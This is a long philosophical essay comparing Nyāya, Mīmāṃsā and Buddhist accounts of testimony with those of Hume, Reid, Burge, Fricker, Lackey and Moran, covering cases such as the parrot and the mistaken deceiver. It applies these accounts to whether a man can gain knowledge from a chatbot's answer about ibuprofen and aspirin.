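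Eyesight is similar. A person with healthy eyes can see that there is a pot on the table without having had an eye test. If an optician tests her eyes the next day and finds nothing wrong, she learns that she really did see the pot, but she already knew it was there. The Nyāya account requires the same distinction in testimony, between knowledge and confirmatory knowledge, which is knowing that one's belief is knowledge. Jayanta says that a hearer who verifies the speaker's credibility establishes that his belief is knowledge, but doesn't thereby turn it into knowledge. Dignāga's inference is still useful, because the man can infer from the pharmacist's record that he learned something from her, even though he learned it when she spoke.

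Scholars describe this position differently. Picascia takes Nyāya to hold that hearers can know without positive evidence about the speaker. Freschi places the school between the two modern camps, because Nyāya says that every cognition (an episode of awareness, such as seeing a pot) needs something beyond itself to count as valid. She thinks its philosophers would agree that positive reasons are necessary but deny that knowledge from testimony reduces to them. Kataoka (2016), in *A Critical Edition of the Prāmāṇya Section of Bhaṭṭa Jayanta's Nyāyamañjarī*, finds that Jayanta distinguishes what makes a cognition valid when it arises from how someone ascertains its validity. This distinction brings the two accounts closer together. The speaker has to be reliable for the cognition to be valid, but the hearer needs evidence of her reliability only to ascertain that the cognition is valid.

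This reply assumes that hearers can act sensibly before they have confirmed anything, and early Nyāya had trouble explaining how. Vātsyāyana had said that successful action depends on knowledge. If this means that people must know that they have knowledge before they act, they face a circle, because they often find out whether they had it by seeing whether their actions succeed. Uddyotakara replied that time has no beginning. Taisei Shida, whom Picascia cites, takes him to mean that people already confirmed in earlier lives that their cognitions were true. Picascia points out that those lives would also have included mistakes, such as taking tin for silver, so memories of them ought to produce doubt as well as confidence.

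Jayanta has a better answer, which he illustrates with two examples. In the first, a doctor prescribes a medicine to a patient who has no independent evidence that it will work. She can take it, since nothing suggests that the doctor is wrong, or she can wait until she has established for herself that it works, which would take anyone without medical training a great deal of time and effort. Jayanta says that patients would be ill more often if they generally doubted their doctors.

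In the other example, a student picks up an unfamiliar treatise. The opening pages state its subject and purpose, but he has no evidence that they are accurate. He would never finish a book if he stopped to confirm this claim and every later one. By reading on, he risks little and will find out within a few days whether the book is any good.

Both examples depend on the difference between grounded and groundless doubts. Any doctor might be mistaken, but that possibility alone gives the patient no particular reason to refuse the medicine. She would have a reason if she heard that her doctor had been confusing two drugs. Gaṅgeśa, following the eleventh-century philosopher Udayana, adds that real doubt must be compatible with what the doubter does. Someone who lights a fire whenever he wants smoke cannot seriously claim to doubt that fire produces smoke.

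Jayanta does require prior confirmation for the Veda. It prescribes sacrifices that demand great effort and expense, ordinary perception cannot reveal their promised results, and rival philosophers dispute the text's authority. He thinks no sensible person would perform such sacrifices without first confirming that the Veda is right. The patient and the student can do without prior confirmation because they will soon see how things turn out and have no grounds for doubt.

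A Buddhist can accept both examples but deny that they concern knowledge. The patient acts reasonably because taking the medicine is her best option, and it would still be her best option if she only thought it would probably help. Dharmakīrti similarly says that people who pursue religious goals may reasonably follow a scripture they have critically examined, since they have no better way to proceed, but that they do not know it is true.

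Jayanta would point to how often people succeed when they act on what others tell them. Picascia thinks this is a serious difficulty for the Buddhists, because Dharmakīrti himself opens one of his treatises by saying that knowledge precedes the achievement of every human goal. If hearers without confirmation lack knowledge, their regular success needs another explanation. This is a fair criticism of Dharmakīrti, but an opponent who doesn't hold that view can easily explain the success, because true beliefs are enough for it. A patient recovers just as well if her doctor guessed the right drug as if the doctor knew it. General success therefore shows that most of what people tell one another about practical matters is true, which makes it reasonable to listen to them, but it does not show that each hearer has knowledge.

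The man's question about ibuprofen falls between Jayanta's cases. It is a medical question, like the patient's, but he will not soon find out whether the answer was right. A patient notices if a fever persists, but the man would feel nothing if ibuprofen blocked aspirin's effect on his platelets, and a later heart attack might have happened anyway. In this respect the claim resembles one about heaven. But he risks little by believing it, since he only has to change when he takes his tablets or ask a pharmacist. If the chatbot had told him that he could safely take the two together at any time, a mistake could have harmed him much more. By Jayanta's reasoning, he would have had a stronger reason to confirm that answer.

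### Valid until something shows otherwise

Kumārila, a seventh-century Mīmāṃsā philosopher, went further than Nyāya in defending unconfirmed belief. He held that every cognition is valid by default and loses this status only by exception. Kataoka lists two kinds of exception in Jayanta's account of the theory: a later cognition contradicts the first, or the person discovers a fault in what caused the first. The man would no longer be entitled to believe the pharmacist if he read a study that refuted what she said, or if he learned that she had mixed up two leaflets. Freschi likens the view to falsificationism, on which a theory stands until evidence refutes it.

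Kumārila's followers support the default with a regress argument. If a cognition needed a second one to confirm it, the second would need a third for the same reason, and so on without end. Nyāya philosophers reply that successful action can end the regress. A person who drinks and quenches her thirst can conclude that she was right when she thought she saw water. Kumārila's followers answer that people also seem to succeed in dreams, and they see no reason to accept the experience of drinking without further confirmation but not the sight of the water.

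Gaṅgeśa objects that if knowledge established its own validity, nobody could doubt a cognition that was in fact knowledge, but people do. This objection works against the claim that a cognition establishes its own validity. But according to Kataoka, Jayanta presents Kumārila's followers as making the weaker claim that a cognition needs nothing else to establish its validity. Someone can hold this weaker view and accept that people sometimes doubt what they know.

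The regress argument succeeds against anyone who demands confirmation for every belief. It has little force against Gaṅgeśa, who, like Kumārila, accepts a cognition unless there is a defeater, and treats the evidence that confirms it the same way. The two would advise a hearer in much the same way in everyday cases, but they differ over undiscovered faults. If the pharmacist is lying and the man never finds out, then according to Nyāya the man never had knowledge, whereas on Kumārila's theory he has no reason to withdraw his belief.

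That difference matters most where errors would go undetected. Mīmāṃsā treats the Veda as the ideal case of default validity, because it has no author whose ignorance or dishonesty could be a fault, and no observation can contradict what it teaches about heaven. Jayanta considered this defence too weak and argued that to know whether words are true, we have to consider who spoke them. He has a point, because a claim that nobody could show to be false would keep its default validity whether or not it was true. The absence of a defeater is good evidence for a claim only if a defeater would probably have turned up if the claim were false. The lack of an author rules out lies, but it also means that the text doesn't come from anyone who knew what it describes.

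The Prābhākara branch of Mīmāṃsā agreed that words naturally communicate knowledge but thought that human speakers interfere with this power. As Freschi explains their view, a hearer becomes suspicious of a human speaker and has to infer that she means what she says and is reliable, and therefore that what she says is true. By the time he has overcome his suspicion, he already knows the fact by inference, and her words only repeat it. The Prābhākaras held that only the Veda, which has no speaker to suspect, gives knowledge through words alone.

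This is implausible as a description of all conversation, since a traveller who asks the way usually sets off in the direction the stranger indicates. It is much more plausible for a hearer who has real doubts. If the man suspects the pharmacist of pushing ibuprofen for the commission, hearing her repeat the advice doesn't help him, and he needs evidence about her or about the drug. Nyāya also calls for confirmation where there is genuine doubt, so the disagreement is about how often hearers have grounds for suspicion.

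A person who consults a chatbot may have such grounds for doubt before the conversation begins, if he knows that language models produce plausible falsehoods. This is a defeater only if they do so often enough on the kind of question he is asking. Otherwise it is just the bare possibility of error that the sick patient may ignore. If a chatbot gets a fifth of birthdays wrong, someone who knows this should not accept a birthday from it without checking. If it is wrong about one common drug interaction in a thousand, someone who knows this has no more reason to hesitate than Jayanta's patient has with a good doctor. A user who knows that the chatbot makes mistakes but not how often is in a harder position, because he can't tell whether his doubt is reasonable.

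## Do hearers need reasons to believe what they are told? Hume, Reid and their successors

Suppose you ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) uses this example to distinguish two camps among English-speaking philosophers. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think you may believe her because nothing counts against it. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think you should suspend judgement until you have some reason to consider her sincere and competent. You seem to have only a stranger's word to go on, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Vulnerability problem.

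### Hume and the record of past reports

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume treats trust in testimony as something we learn from experience. Nobody could work out by thought alone that fire consumes wood; we expect it because we have seen it happen. Likewise, he argues, we trust witnesses because we have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". Experience has also taught us that people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without these lessons, he thinks, we would have no confidence in testimony at all.

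Since trust comes from experience, it should be only as strong as the experience behind it. According to Hume, a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one give us a fairly strong assurance. He recommends subtracting the smaller number from the larger, which is crude because it gives a hundred against fifty the same weight as fifty against none, but the principle that trust should match experience doesn't depend on this method.

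Testimony's track record also varies with the kind of report. Hume remarks that in country towns two young people of equal rank cannot meet twice without the whole neighbourhood saying they will marry, so a sensible person ignores such news until better evidence confirms it. He also distrusts witnesses who contradict each other, have an interest in the matter, hesitate, or insist too violently, and he requires stronger testimony for an improbable story than for an ordinary one.

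Philosophers usually read Hume as a global reductionist, who thinks we can justify our trust in testimony as a whole by observing that reports generally match the facts. Freschi cites Axel Gelfert's objection that this interpretation relies on the discussion of miracles and neglects Hume's views on everyday conversation. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, notes that Dan O'Brien even finds an anti-reductionist in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, though most scholars disagree. The essay on miracles itself gives mixed support to the global reading. Its remarks about memory and shame concern human testimony in general, but its example of the marriages concerns a single kind of report.

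C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that the global check cannot work, whoever proposed it. The check depends on what "we" have observed, and Coady asked who "we" are. If "we" means humanity, each of us knows about nearly all of these observations only from other people's reports, so the check assumes what it was supposed to establish. If "we" means a single person, the observations are far too few. Most people have never watched a birth, examined the circulation of the blood, or measured how far away the stars are.

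Coady also argued that testimony could not have failed such a check completely. A visitor to a community whose reports never matched the facts could not learn which of its words referred to trees and which to rain, and so could not identify anything its members said as a report. If this is right, a shared language guarantees some connection between reports and facts. But the guarantee covers only simple statements such as "It's raining", from which people learn what words mean. A community could get these right and still be wrong about every medicine it used.

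A reductionist can answer the objection that people have made too few observations by pointing out that a sample doesn't have to be large. People check directions, opening hours and weather reports for themselves all the time and find most of them correct. These checks support everyday testimony, but they all concern things that are nearby and easy to observe. They therefore give much less support to testimony about subjects such as platelets or distant stars, where people depend most on others. Dignāga's inference from checked to unchecked statements has the same weakness.

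### Reid's two principles

In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*), Reid denies that trust begins with evidence. He thinks God has given people two dispositions that "tally with each other". The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what we think. Even the greatest liars, he says, speak the truth a hundred times for every lie, and people lie only for the sake of something else, as they take medicine. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others tell us. It is unlimited in small children, and experience of deceit gradually restrains it.

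Reid's evidence is that children trust more than adults do. If trust came from reasoning and experience, the most experienced people would be the most trusting, and children would believe nothing and so learn nothing. He also rejects the idea that we trust people because they have promised to be truthful, since we would already have to trust them to rely on the promise.

A follower of Hume could accept all this as psychology and still ask whether children are right to believe what they hear. Reid's best answer is that the same question applies to beliefs based on experience. Someone who has often seen cold freeze water expects it to do so tomorrow, although their observations cover only the past. Reid agrees with Hume that this expectation doesn't come from reasoning, and he attributes it to instinct. So a person who insists on checking a witness's record, rather than trusting the witness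 by instinct, still relies on the instinct to expect the future to resemble the past.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof that testimony is reliable before we use it, but doesn't demand the same of our other sources of belief. It doesn't show that the two instincts are equally dependable. The principle of veracity also connects words only with what the speaker thinks, and a sincere speaker can be mistaken. For example, a man who wrongly believes that all painkillers are alike still follows Reid's principle when he says so.

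Reid gives evidence a larger role than the label "anti-reductionist" suggests. On his account, adults learn to distrust some testimony and find good reasons to rely on other testimony. When many disinterested witnesses agree and could not have colluded, he says, their testimony may gain an irresistible strength, compared to which its "native and intrinsic authority is very inconsiderable".

### Burge and the rational source

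The American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to defend Reid's conclusion without relying on facts about human nature. His "Content Preservation" (1993) proposed the Acceptance Principle, which entitles a person to accept anything that someone presents to him as true, as long as he understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. Burge distinguishes entitlement from justification, which is warrant that consists of reasons. An entitlement is a warrant that the believer need not understand or even have access to, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains. A child who sees a ball is entitled to believe that a ball is there, although she has no concept of a perceptual state and could not explain why she should trust her eyesight.

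Graham reconstructs Burge's main argument in three steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because expressing a proposition takes a being with beliefs, intentions and reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings mostly have true beliefs and present them to others.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, unless something indicates otherwise.

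Lying threatens the second step, because it can be rational. A pharmacist who earns a commission on ibuprofen may gain by hiding its interaction with aspirin. Burge accepts this, but replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. The pharmacist who lies serves her own interests but compromises this function. A hearer may presume that a speaker is rational in both respects until he has a particular reason to suspect that she isn't.

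Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge can derive it from the nature of reason. Something can have a function and seldom fulfil it. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, but hardly any do. A rabbit's alarm system can keep rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth, it doesn't follow that rational speakers usually present it. People also learned much of what they report through perception, and Burge himself later gave up the claim that perception is reliable by its very nature. Finally, reason might have the function of reaching the truth, whatever the thinker would like to believe, but not of passing it on to others.

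These objections are convincing, because nothing in the idea of a rational being rules out a community of clever, secretive liars.

 

Without that derivation, the Acceptance Principle depends on the contingent fact that people mostly tell the truth, which brings Burge close to Reid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge has also withdrawn the separate claim that some beliefs from testimony owe none of their warrant to experience. He now thinks that perceiving the words always contributes some of the warrant, but he still defends the Acceptance Principle.

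### Fricker and the watchful hearer

In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues that a hearer should assess whether the speaker is trustworthy on the occasion in question, meaning sincere and competent about what she is saying. The hearer doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. Philosophers call this position local reductionism. The paper appeared in *Knowing from Words*, a collection that Bimal Matilal and Arindam Chakrabarti edited to bring Indian and English-speaking philosophers together. Freschi credits the book with launching the modern study of testimony.

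DuVall describes the assessment as a search for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend tells you that she has seen flying saucers, you wonder whether she is joking, has lost her mind or really saw them. You should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Fricker thinks it is gullible to presume this without any assessment. Hearers need not assess speakers deliberately, but they must be alert enough to notice signs of untrustworthiness.

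Critics suspect that this demand is either too weak or too strong. You know very little about the stranger from Spokane. If her friendly manner is enough, Fricker's view hardly differs from Reid's, and Dharmakīrti pointed out that manner is a poor guide. If you need more evidence than that, the demand rules out believing her. Fricker can reply that the stranger's manner is a small part of your evidence. You also know that people are seldom wrong about where they grew up and seldom gain anything by lying about it. Most adults know many things like this.

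The reply works for adults, but they got much of that knowledge from other people. Fricker accepts that children begin by simply trusting adults, and asks only that mature hearers be able to support their trust now. Her position is reasonable, but it gives up the original aim of tracing all the warrant for testimony back to perception, memory and inference.

### Lackey and Moran on the speaker's part

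In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues that speaker and hearer must both contribute to justifying the hearer's belief, a view known as dualism. One of her examples concerns Fred, who has excellent reasons to trust Helen. Helen tells him that Pauline is an authority on wild birds, and Pauline tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. This is true, but Helen was wrong about Pauline, who is thoroughly unreliable about birds. Fred has good reasons for his belief but is right only by luck. Lackey concludes that the hearer's reasons are not enough unless the speaker's statement is reliable.

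In another example, Sam sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and it begins with a report that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. The report is true and the diary is reliable. But Sam doesn't know whether aliens of this kind tend to be honest, or whether their books that look like diaries are fiction. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for him to believe the report, even though he has no evidence against it. In her view, he needs some positive reason to believe it, though that reason doesn't have to provide all of his warrant.

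Small children seem to be a counterexample to the view that hearers need reasons, since they learn from their parents without having reasons to trust them. Lackey answers that a child too young to have such reasons is also too young to recognise defeaters, so anti-reductionists, who require hearers to have no defeaters, face the same difficulty. But their requirement is easier for a child to meet, because a child who can't weigh evidence has no defeaters by default, and nobody has reasons by default. Lackey's requirement that hearers have reasons is more convincing for adults, especially those dealing with an unfamiliar kind of source.

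Richard Moran, who defends the assurance view in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), objects to treating what people tell us as evidence. A footprint is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it, but a person who tells you something gives you her assurance that it is so and takes responsibility for its truth. You then believe *her*, and you can reproach her if she turns out to be wrong.

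Lackey and others raise the case of an eavesdropper who overhears someone at the next table say that a road is closed. He has received no assurance, but he seems to learn as much as the person addressed. People can also give their word in good faith about things they know nothing about. Moran can reply that the eavesdropper uses the remark as evidence, and that an assurance counts only if the speaker is in a position to give it. This preserves his account of what telling someone involves, but whether the hearer should believe the speaker then depends mostly on the speaker's competence. Responsibility still matters indirectly, because a pharmacist who will have to answer for a mistake has good reason to check the leaflet.

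### What a model supplies

The man with the sore knee is as disposed to believe a chatbot's sentence as a person's, because it looks like something a person would write. Reid's principle of credulity therefore operates as usual. Reid thought trust was safe because this principle was matched by the principle of veracity, but veracity is a fact about human nature, and a network does not acquire it in pretraining. The network does acquire some of its effects, since most of the people who wrote the training text meant what they said. However, later training can favour answers that raters like, and a model can produce a date of birth that no writer ever gave.

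Reid also counted testimony among what he called the social operations of the mind. Boeker argues in *Thomas Reid on Promises and Social Operations of the Human Mind* that such an operation takes at least two intelligent beings, who each do their part and make their thoughts known. On this view, if a chatbot has no thoughts to make known, no social operation takes place even when a person believes what it says.

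*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements in Burge's argument, one to rely on your understanding of the words and the other to rely on the rationality of their source. The man plainly has the first. The chatbot's sentence is also evidence of rational beings, because without their writing the model would produce gibberish. But the argument needs a rational source who presents this particular proposition as true. Even if every author in the training data were rational and honest, the model could still combine their words into a falsehood. An intelligible sentence is therefore good evidence that rational people contributed to the training data, but much weaker evidence that the sentence is true.

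On Graham's interpretation, Burge holds that a hearer is entitled to trust what he is told only if such trust is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired their language. The hearer keeps this entitlement if he leaves those conditions without any sign that he has. Someone who reads an AI-written page and thinks a person wrote it may therefore be entitled to believe it. The man knows that he is using a chatbot, so he has reason to think that conditions are different. He may lack the entitlement that a less informed reader would have, and need evidence about the chatbot instead.

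Language models lack some of the signs that Fricker's hearers look for. A witness may hesitate because she is unsure, but a model's tone depends on how developers trained it. But her method of explaining the utterance works surprisingly well. The man can ask why the model produced the sentence about ibuprofen. A good explanation is that many medical texts describe the interaction, and they describe it because researchers observed it in platelets. The truth of the sentence is part of that explanation. If the model gives a date of birth for someone obscure, the best explanation may be that a date had to come next and this one was plausible, whatever the true date was. The man has to know something about how models work to reason like this. He can also look for simpler signs, such as whether the answer changes when he asks again.

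A track record is the easiest ground for trust for a model to supply, because Hume's account of evidence requires only regularity, not beliefs or good intentions. But our experience of human memory, honesty and shame is not evidence about a model, so we have to establish its reliability from scratch. Hume's advice to vary trust with the kind of report applies directly to models. His suspicion of extraordinary stories helps less, because models' false answers tend to sound ordinary.

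The man has checked only a dozen of the chatbot's answers himself. A published test may cover thousands, but he knows its results only because the testers report them. Coady's circle reappears in a milder form, which isn't vicious because the man can trust the testers without already trusting the chatbot. But his evidence about the chatbot then rests on human testimony, and he could end up like Fred, with excellent reasons to trust someone who is wrong about the source.

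Moran's requirement is the hardest to meet, because nobody gave the man their word that ibuprofen can weaken aspirin's effect. The developer might promise that the chatbot makes few errors about drugs, but that would be a company's assurance about a product, and the man would still have to infer from it that this particular sentence is probably true.

DuVall concludes that a model cannot be a credible ordinary testifier under reductionism, anti-reductionism or dualism, so a belief based merely on its word is unjustified, although a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions. This is plausible for anti-reductionism, since models lack what Reid and Burge relied on. It matters less for reductionism, because reductionists never thought anyone's mere word was enough. A user who knows that a model has a good record on the relevant kind of question has the evidence Hume asked for,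 and may also meet Lackey's conditions if the answer is in fact reliable. Someone who comes across a chatbot without knowing what it is is in a position like Sam's in the forest, but can leave that position by learning how well the chatbot performs.

### The two traditions compared

Lackey separates reductionists from anti-reductionists by asking whether knowledge from testimony requires positive reasons, and whether the warrant testimony provides ultimately reduces to the warrant provided by perception, memory and inference. Freschi applies both questions to Indian philosophy.

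| Position | Are positive reasons necessary? | Does the warrant reduce to other sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume, as usually read | Yes | Yes |
| Vaiśeṣika and the Buddhist epistemologists | Yes | Yes |
| Reid and Burge | No | No |
| Kumārila's branch of Mīmāṃsā | No | No |
| Lackey | Yes | No |
| Nyāya, according to Freschi | Yes | No |
| Nyāya, according to Picascia | No | No |

The Indian reductionists are closer to Fricker than to the textbook version of Hume. Freschi points out that they try to reduce particular statements to particular inferences and never attempt to justify testimony as a whole. Coady's objection about too few observations therefore doesn't directly apply to them, though they still have to explain how a hearer knows enough about each speaker.

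The disagreement about Nyāya depends largely on what counts as a "positive reason". For Freschi, it is the speaker's reliability, which she describes as an additional quality of the source. She denies that the hearer uses it as a premise to infer that the statement is true, so the warrant doesn't reduce to inference. Picascia instead considers what the hearer has to supply, and finds that reasons aren't required.

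Both descriptions can be correct if a belief needs a warrant but the hearer doesn't have to possess it. In Burge's terms, the pharmacist's reliability can give the man an entitlement without a justification. Lackey's first question is about reasons the hearer has, so Picascia's "no" answers it directly, while Freschi's "yes" answers a related question, whether the belief needs any support beyond the statement. Freschi's Nyāya therefore has little in common with Lackey, despite their identical answers in the table. Lackey would require Sam to find out about aliens before believing the diary, whereas Nyāya would let him learn from it if its author was reliable.

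The distinction doesn't fully remove the disagreement. For Freschi, a person's knowledge that his eyes recently passed a test is one of the things that validate what he sees, and the person himself has this knowledge. Picascia is right only if the person needs it just for confirmatory knowledge, as Jayanta's account suggests.

Nyāya and Burge both hold that the hearer's warrant depends partly on something outside the hearer. For Burge, it depends on how reliable trust is in normal conditions, and for early Nyāya, on whether this speaker is reliable now. Suppose that the pharmacist, after years of good advice, starts inventing her answers this morning, and one of them happens to be true. Burge would say that the man is still entitled to believe her, because he is listening as competently as ever and nothing has warned him. Early Nyāya philosophers would treat her like the liar who was accidentally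 right about the pot, and say that the man has learned nothing from her.

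## Can a speaker that understands nothing pass on knowledge?

Nyāya philosophers also discussed speakers that, unlike a pharmacist who invents her answers, don't understand what they say. In a case that Das reconstructs from their debates, a parrot behind a door strings words together at random and, imitating the voice of the hearer's friend, says "There is a pot in the next room." The hearer can't see the parrot, thinks his friend is speaking, and believes her. There is in fact a pot there.

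A companion case is the mistaken deceiver, who says there is a pot because he wrongly thinks there isn't one. He understands his sentence, but his hearer, like the parrot's, is right only by luck. The parrot could just as easily have said there was a cow in the next room, and the deceiver would have said there was a pot even if the room had been empty.

### A definition that lets luck in

Early Nyāya philosophers have to deny that either hearer gains knowledge, because neither speaker knows about the pot or wants to convey the truth. Jayanta and Udayana thought that the causes of knowledge must not only be free from faults but also include a "virtue" (*guṇa*), something positive that guarantees the truth. The parrot has no wish to deceive and no mistaken opinions about pots, but nothing about it makes its sentences true.

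The same philosophers, however, defined knowledge as a true awareness that is not a memory. They excluded memory because remembering only brings back what a person has already learned. The hearer's belief about the pot is true and is not a memory, so it satisfies the definition. Gaṅgeśa's more precise version has the same problem. In it, someone has knowledge if, without relying on memory, he attributes to a thing a feature that it has. The hearer attributes a pot to the next room, and the room contains one. Apart from ruling out memory, the definition sets no condition on how he came to believe this.

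Gaṅgeśa discussed similar luck in inference. Someone mistakes mist on a hill for smoke and concludes that there is a fire there, and by chance there is one. An opponent might say that this conclusion is false, because it is about the fire that goes with the imagined smoke, not the fire on the hill. Gaṅgeśa borrows a reply from Śrīharṣa, which works best with a different example. A man who believes that all horned animals are cows sees horns in the distance and concludes that the animal is a cow, and it is one. There is only one property of being a cow, so he can't have attributed the wrong one, and his conclusion is true despite his bad reasoning.

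Gaṅgeśa seems to contradict himself about testimony. He defines it as a source of knowledge only when a true awareness of the content causes the utterance, and the parrot has no such awareness. An opponent from the Mīmāṃsā school raises this objection and rejects the reply that the hearer learns only that somebody mentioned a pot. Someone who understands a well-formed sentence and doesn't doubt it comes to believe that there is a pot, not just that someone said so.

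### God behind the parrot

Gaṅgeśa attributes one solution to "those who know the tradition". According to Nyāya, God (Īśvara) is an agent in everything that happens, including a parrot's utterances, and God knows about the pot. God's true awareness therefore backs the parrot's sentence. One might object that God would also back lies, so no testimony could be false. Gaṅgeśa answers that God has no false awareness, so a false sentence lacks the backing that testimony requires.

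Jayadeva, a fifteenth-century commentator, explains why someone might appeal to God's awareness to account for the mistaken deceiver's true statement. The deceiver may imagine a pot while he composes his lie, and what he imagines is true. But if this lucky thought were enough, some true sentences would owe their authority to knowledge and others to supposition, and Nyāya would have to recognise an additional source of knowledge. Appealing to God's awareness avoids this by giving all true testimony the same basis.

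Das finds the solution somewhat ad hoc. God's awareness backs every true sentence and no false one, so saying that it backs a sentence adds nothing to saying that the sentence is true. God's involvement also doesn't make the parrot right more often.

### Nothing upstream of the hearer

Gaṅgeśa's own solution removes the requirement on the speaker. Das calls it epistemic localism, because only the sentence and the hearer matter, not earlier causes. Knowledge now comes from the sentence's semantic fitness, or from the hearer's correct awareness that it is fit. On Das's interpretation, a sentence is fit if no one has knowledge that refutes it. God knows everything, so God's knowledge refutes every false sentence, and only true sentences are fit. This is stricter than the notion of fitness described earlier, which allowed false sentences. The sentence about the pot is true and the hearer correctly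 takes it to be fit, so he gains knowledge, whatever produced the words.

Gaṅgeśa supports this by considering why people speak. When a farmer tells a farmhand to bring the cow, she chooses her words because she thinks they will make him understand. She doesn't need to be aware that the sentence is true, since she could utter the same words without that awareness, as a parrot does. This argument shows that a sentence can be produced without a knowledgeable speaker, but not that the speaker's knowledge makes no difference to the hearer. If the friend herself says there is a pot, she says so rather than the opposite because she knows it, which is why people who listen to her are usually right.

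Localism has some odd consequences, which Gaṅgeśa accepts. The Sanskrit word *hari* can mean the god Viṣṇu or a lion. In an example that Das develops from the commentator Mathurānātha, a believer tells an atheist that Hari exists, and the atheist thinks she means a lion. Lions exist, so he has formed a true belief from a sentence he misunderstood. Gaṅgeśa counts this belief as knowledge, though he adds that the sentence is not a source of knowledge about what the speaker meant.

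Localism also undermines an argument for the existence of God. Udayana had reasoned that people gain knowledge from the Veda, so its author must have known truths that no human being could discover alone. This doesn't follow if hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who has none. Gaṅgeśa believed in God, but he was willing to give up a useful argument for the sake of localism.

A hearer can still fail to learn from a true sentence. If he has misleading evidence that the speaker is a liar, he can't reasonably take her sentence to be fit, and he gains no knowledge from it. But if he has no such reason for doubt, the theory says he gains knowledge from a lucky truth just as he would from an expert's considered answer. Das observes that the early Nyāya concept of knowledge resembles the modern one, which excludes truths reached by luck. Gaṅgeśa's concept is broader. A modern philosopher could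 agree that the hearer has acquired true information about the pot and still deny that he knows it is there.

### Did Gaṅgeśa really accept the parrot?

Other scholars deny that Gaṅgeśa counted these cases as knowledge. Stephen Phillips holds that in Gaṅgeśa's system, knowledge must be both true and produced in the right way. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Gaṅgeśa calls the parrot a "Gettier case", after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Das reports two arguments for this reading. Pradyot Kumar Mukhopadhyay argues that a sentence is a source of knowledge only if the speaker has the right virtues. Phillips argues that the hearer must be aware of the speaker's intention, and in these cases the hearer isn't.

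Das replies to Phillips with two suggestions from Rucidatta, another commentator. The hearer may be grasping God's intention, or the requirement to grasp the speaker's intention may apply only to other kinds of utterance. Phillips's own article also weakens his argument, because it says that for Gaṅgeśa hearers need to know the speaker's intention only in some cases, such as ambiguous sentences.

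The texts support Das. Gaṅgeśa writes that a sentence from such a speaker is a source of knowledge when it agrees with the facts, and his son Vardhamāna says the same about the mistaken deceiver. In *Reply to Vaidya, Guhe, and Williams on the Bloomsbury Translation*, Phillips concedes that some later Nyāya philosophers apparently took such positions on luck, but he calls those positions "absurd". Even if they are absurd, Gaṅgeśa could still have held them. But Phillips's view is more plausible as an account of knowledge, because a hearer who relied on the parrot again would probably come to believe something false.

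According to the Encyclopedia, a hearer who knows that a parrot is speaking can't learn from it that there is a pot, even if the sentence is true. The Encyclopedia's explanation is that he doesn't put the sounds together as words and a sentence, so he gains no testimonial knowledge. It seems more likely that he would understand the words but see no reason to believe them, in which case he still wouldn't learn about the pot from the parrot.

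The man with the sore knee knows that he is using a chatbot, so it matters which knowledge about a speaker prevents a listener from learning from what it says. If knowing that the speaker is not an *āpta*, or reliable speaker, is enough, he may be unable to learn from any chatbot in this way. If the listener must know that the words have no connection with the facts, the man is prevented from learning only when he has reason to think that this is true of the chatbot. The second explanation is better because it also covers a human speaker who answers at random.

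Philosophers disagree about what such a block takes away. In an example of Anand Vaidya's, Maya, a thirsty traveller, thinks she sees water, and a friend tells her that people often think they see water there when there is none. Vaidya thinks that, on Gaṅgeśa's view, Maya might keep her entitlement to the belief and lose only the right to assert it. Phillips thinks she loses the entitlement too. Phillips is right that she should stop relying on what she sees, because her friend has told her that it is unreliable there.

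### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Freschi (2013), in *testimony and requisites of witness*, connects the mistaken deceiver with Jennifer Lackey's view that a speaker's statements matter more than her beliefs. Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine-year-olds. Stella believes in creationism on faith, but she recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. They seem to have learned it from her, although she doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it.

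Lackey uses Stella as a counterexample to the principle that a speaker can't give hearers knowledge she lacks. Carter and Nickel discuss several replies in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Paul Faulkner accepts that Stella doesn't know what she teaches, but points out that somebody earlier in the chain did. Robert Audi doubts that her pupils know it if they rely on her word alone. She would teach whatever the school required, true or false, so her testimony isn't safe, meaning it could easily have been wrong. The pupils may know if they also have reason to think the school requires only truths, but then their knowledge doesn't come entirely from testimony.

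Audi's objection depends on how easily the school could have required a falsehood. If the school chooses its curriculum carefully, Stella's obedience doesn't make her unreliable. In the original case she also consults good sources herself. In *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, Zimmerman (2008) agrees that hearers can learn from people who don't believe what they say, as long as the testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. Testimony is sensitive if the speaker would not have given it if it were false. The mistaken deceiver's testimony is not sensitive, because he would have mentioned a pot even if there had been none.

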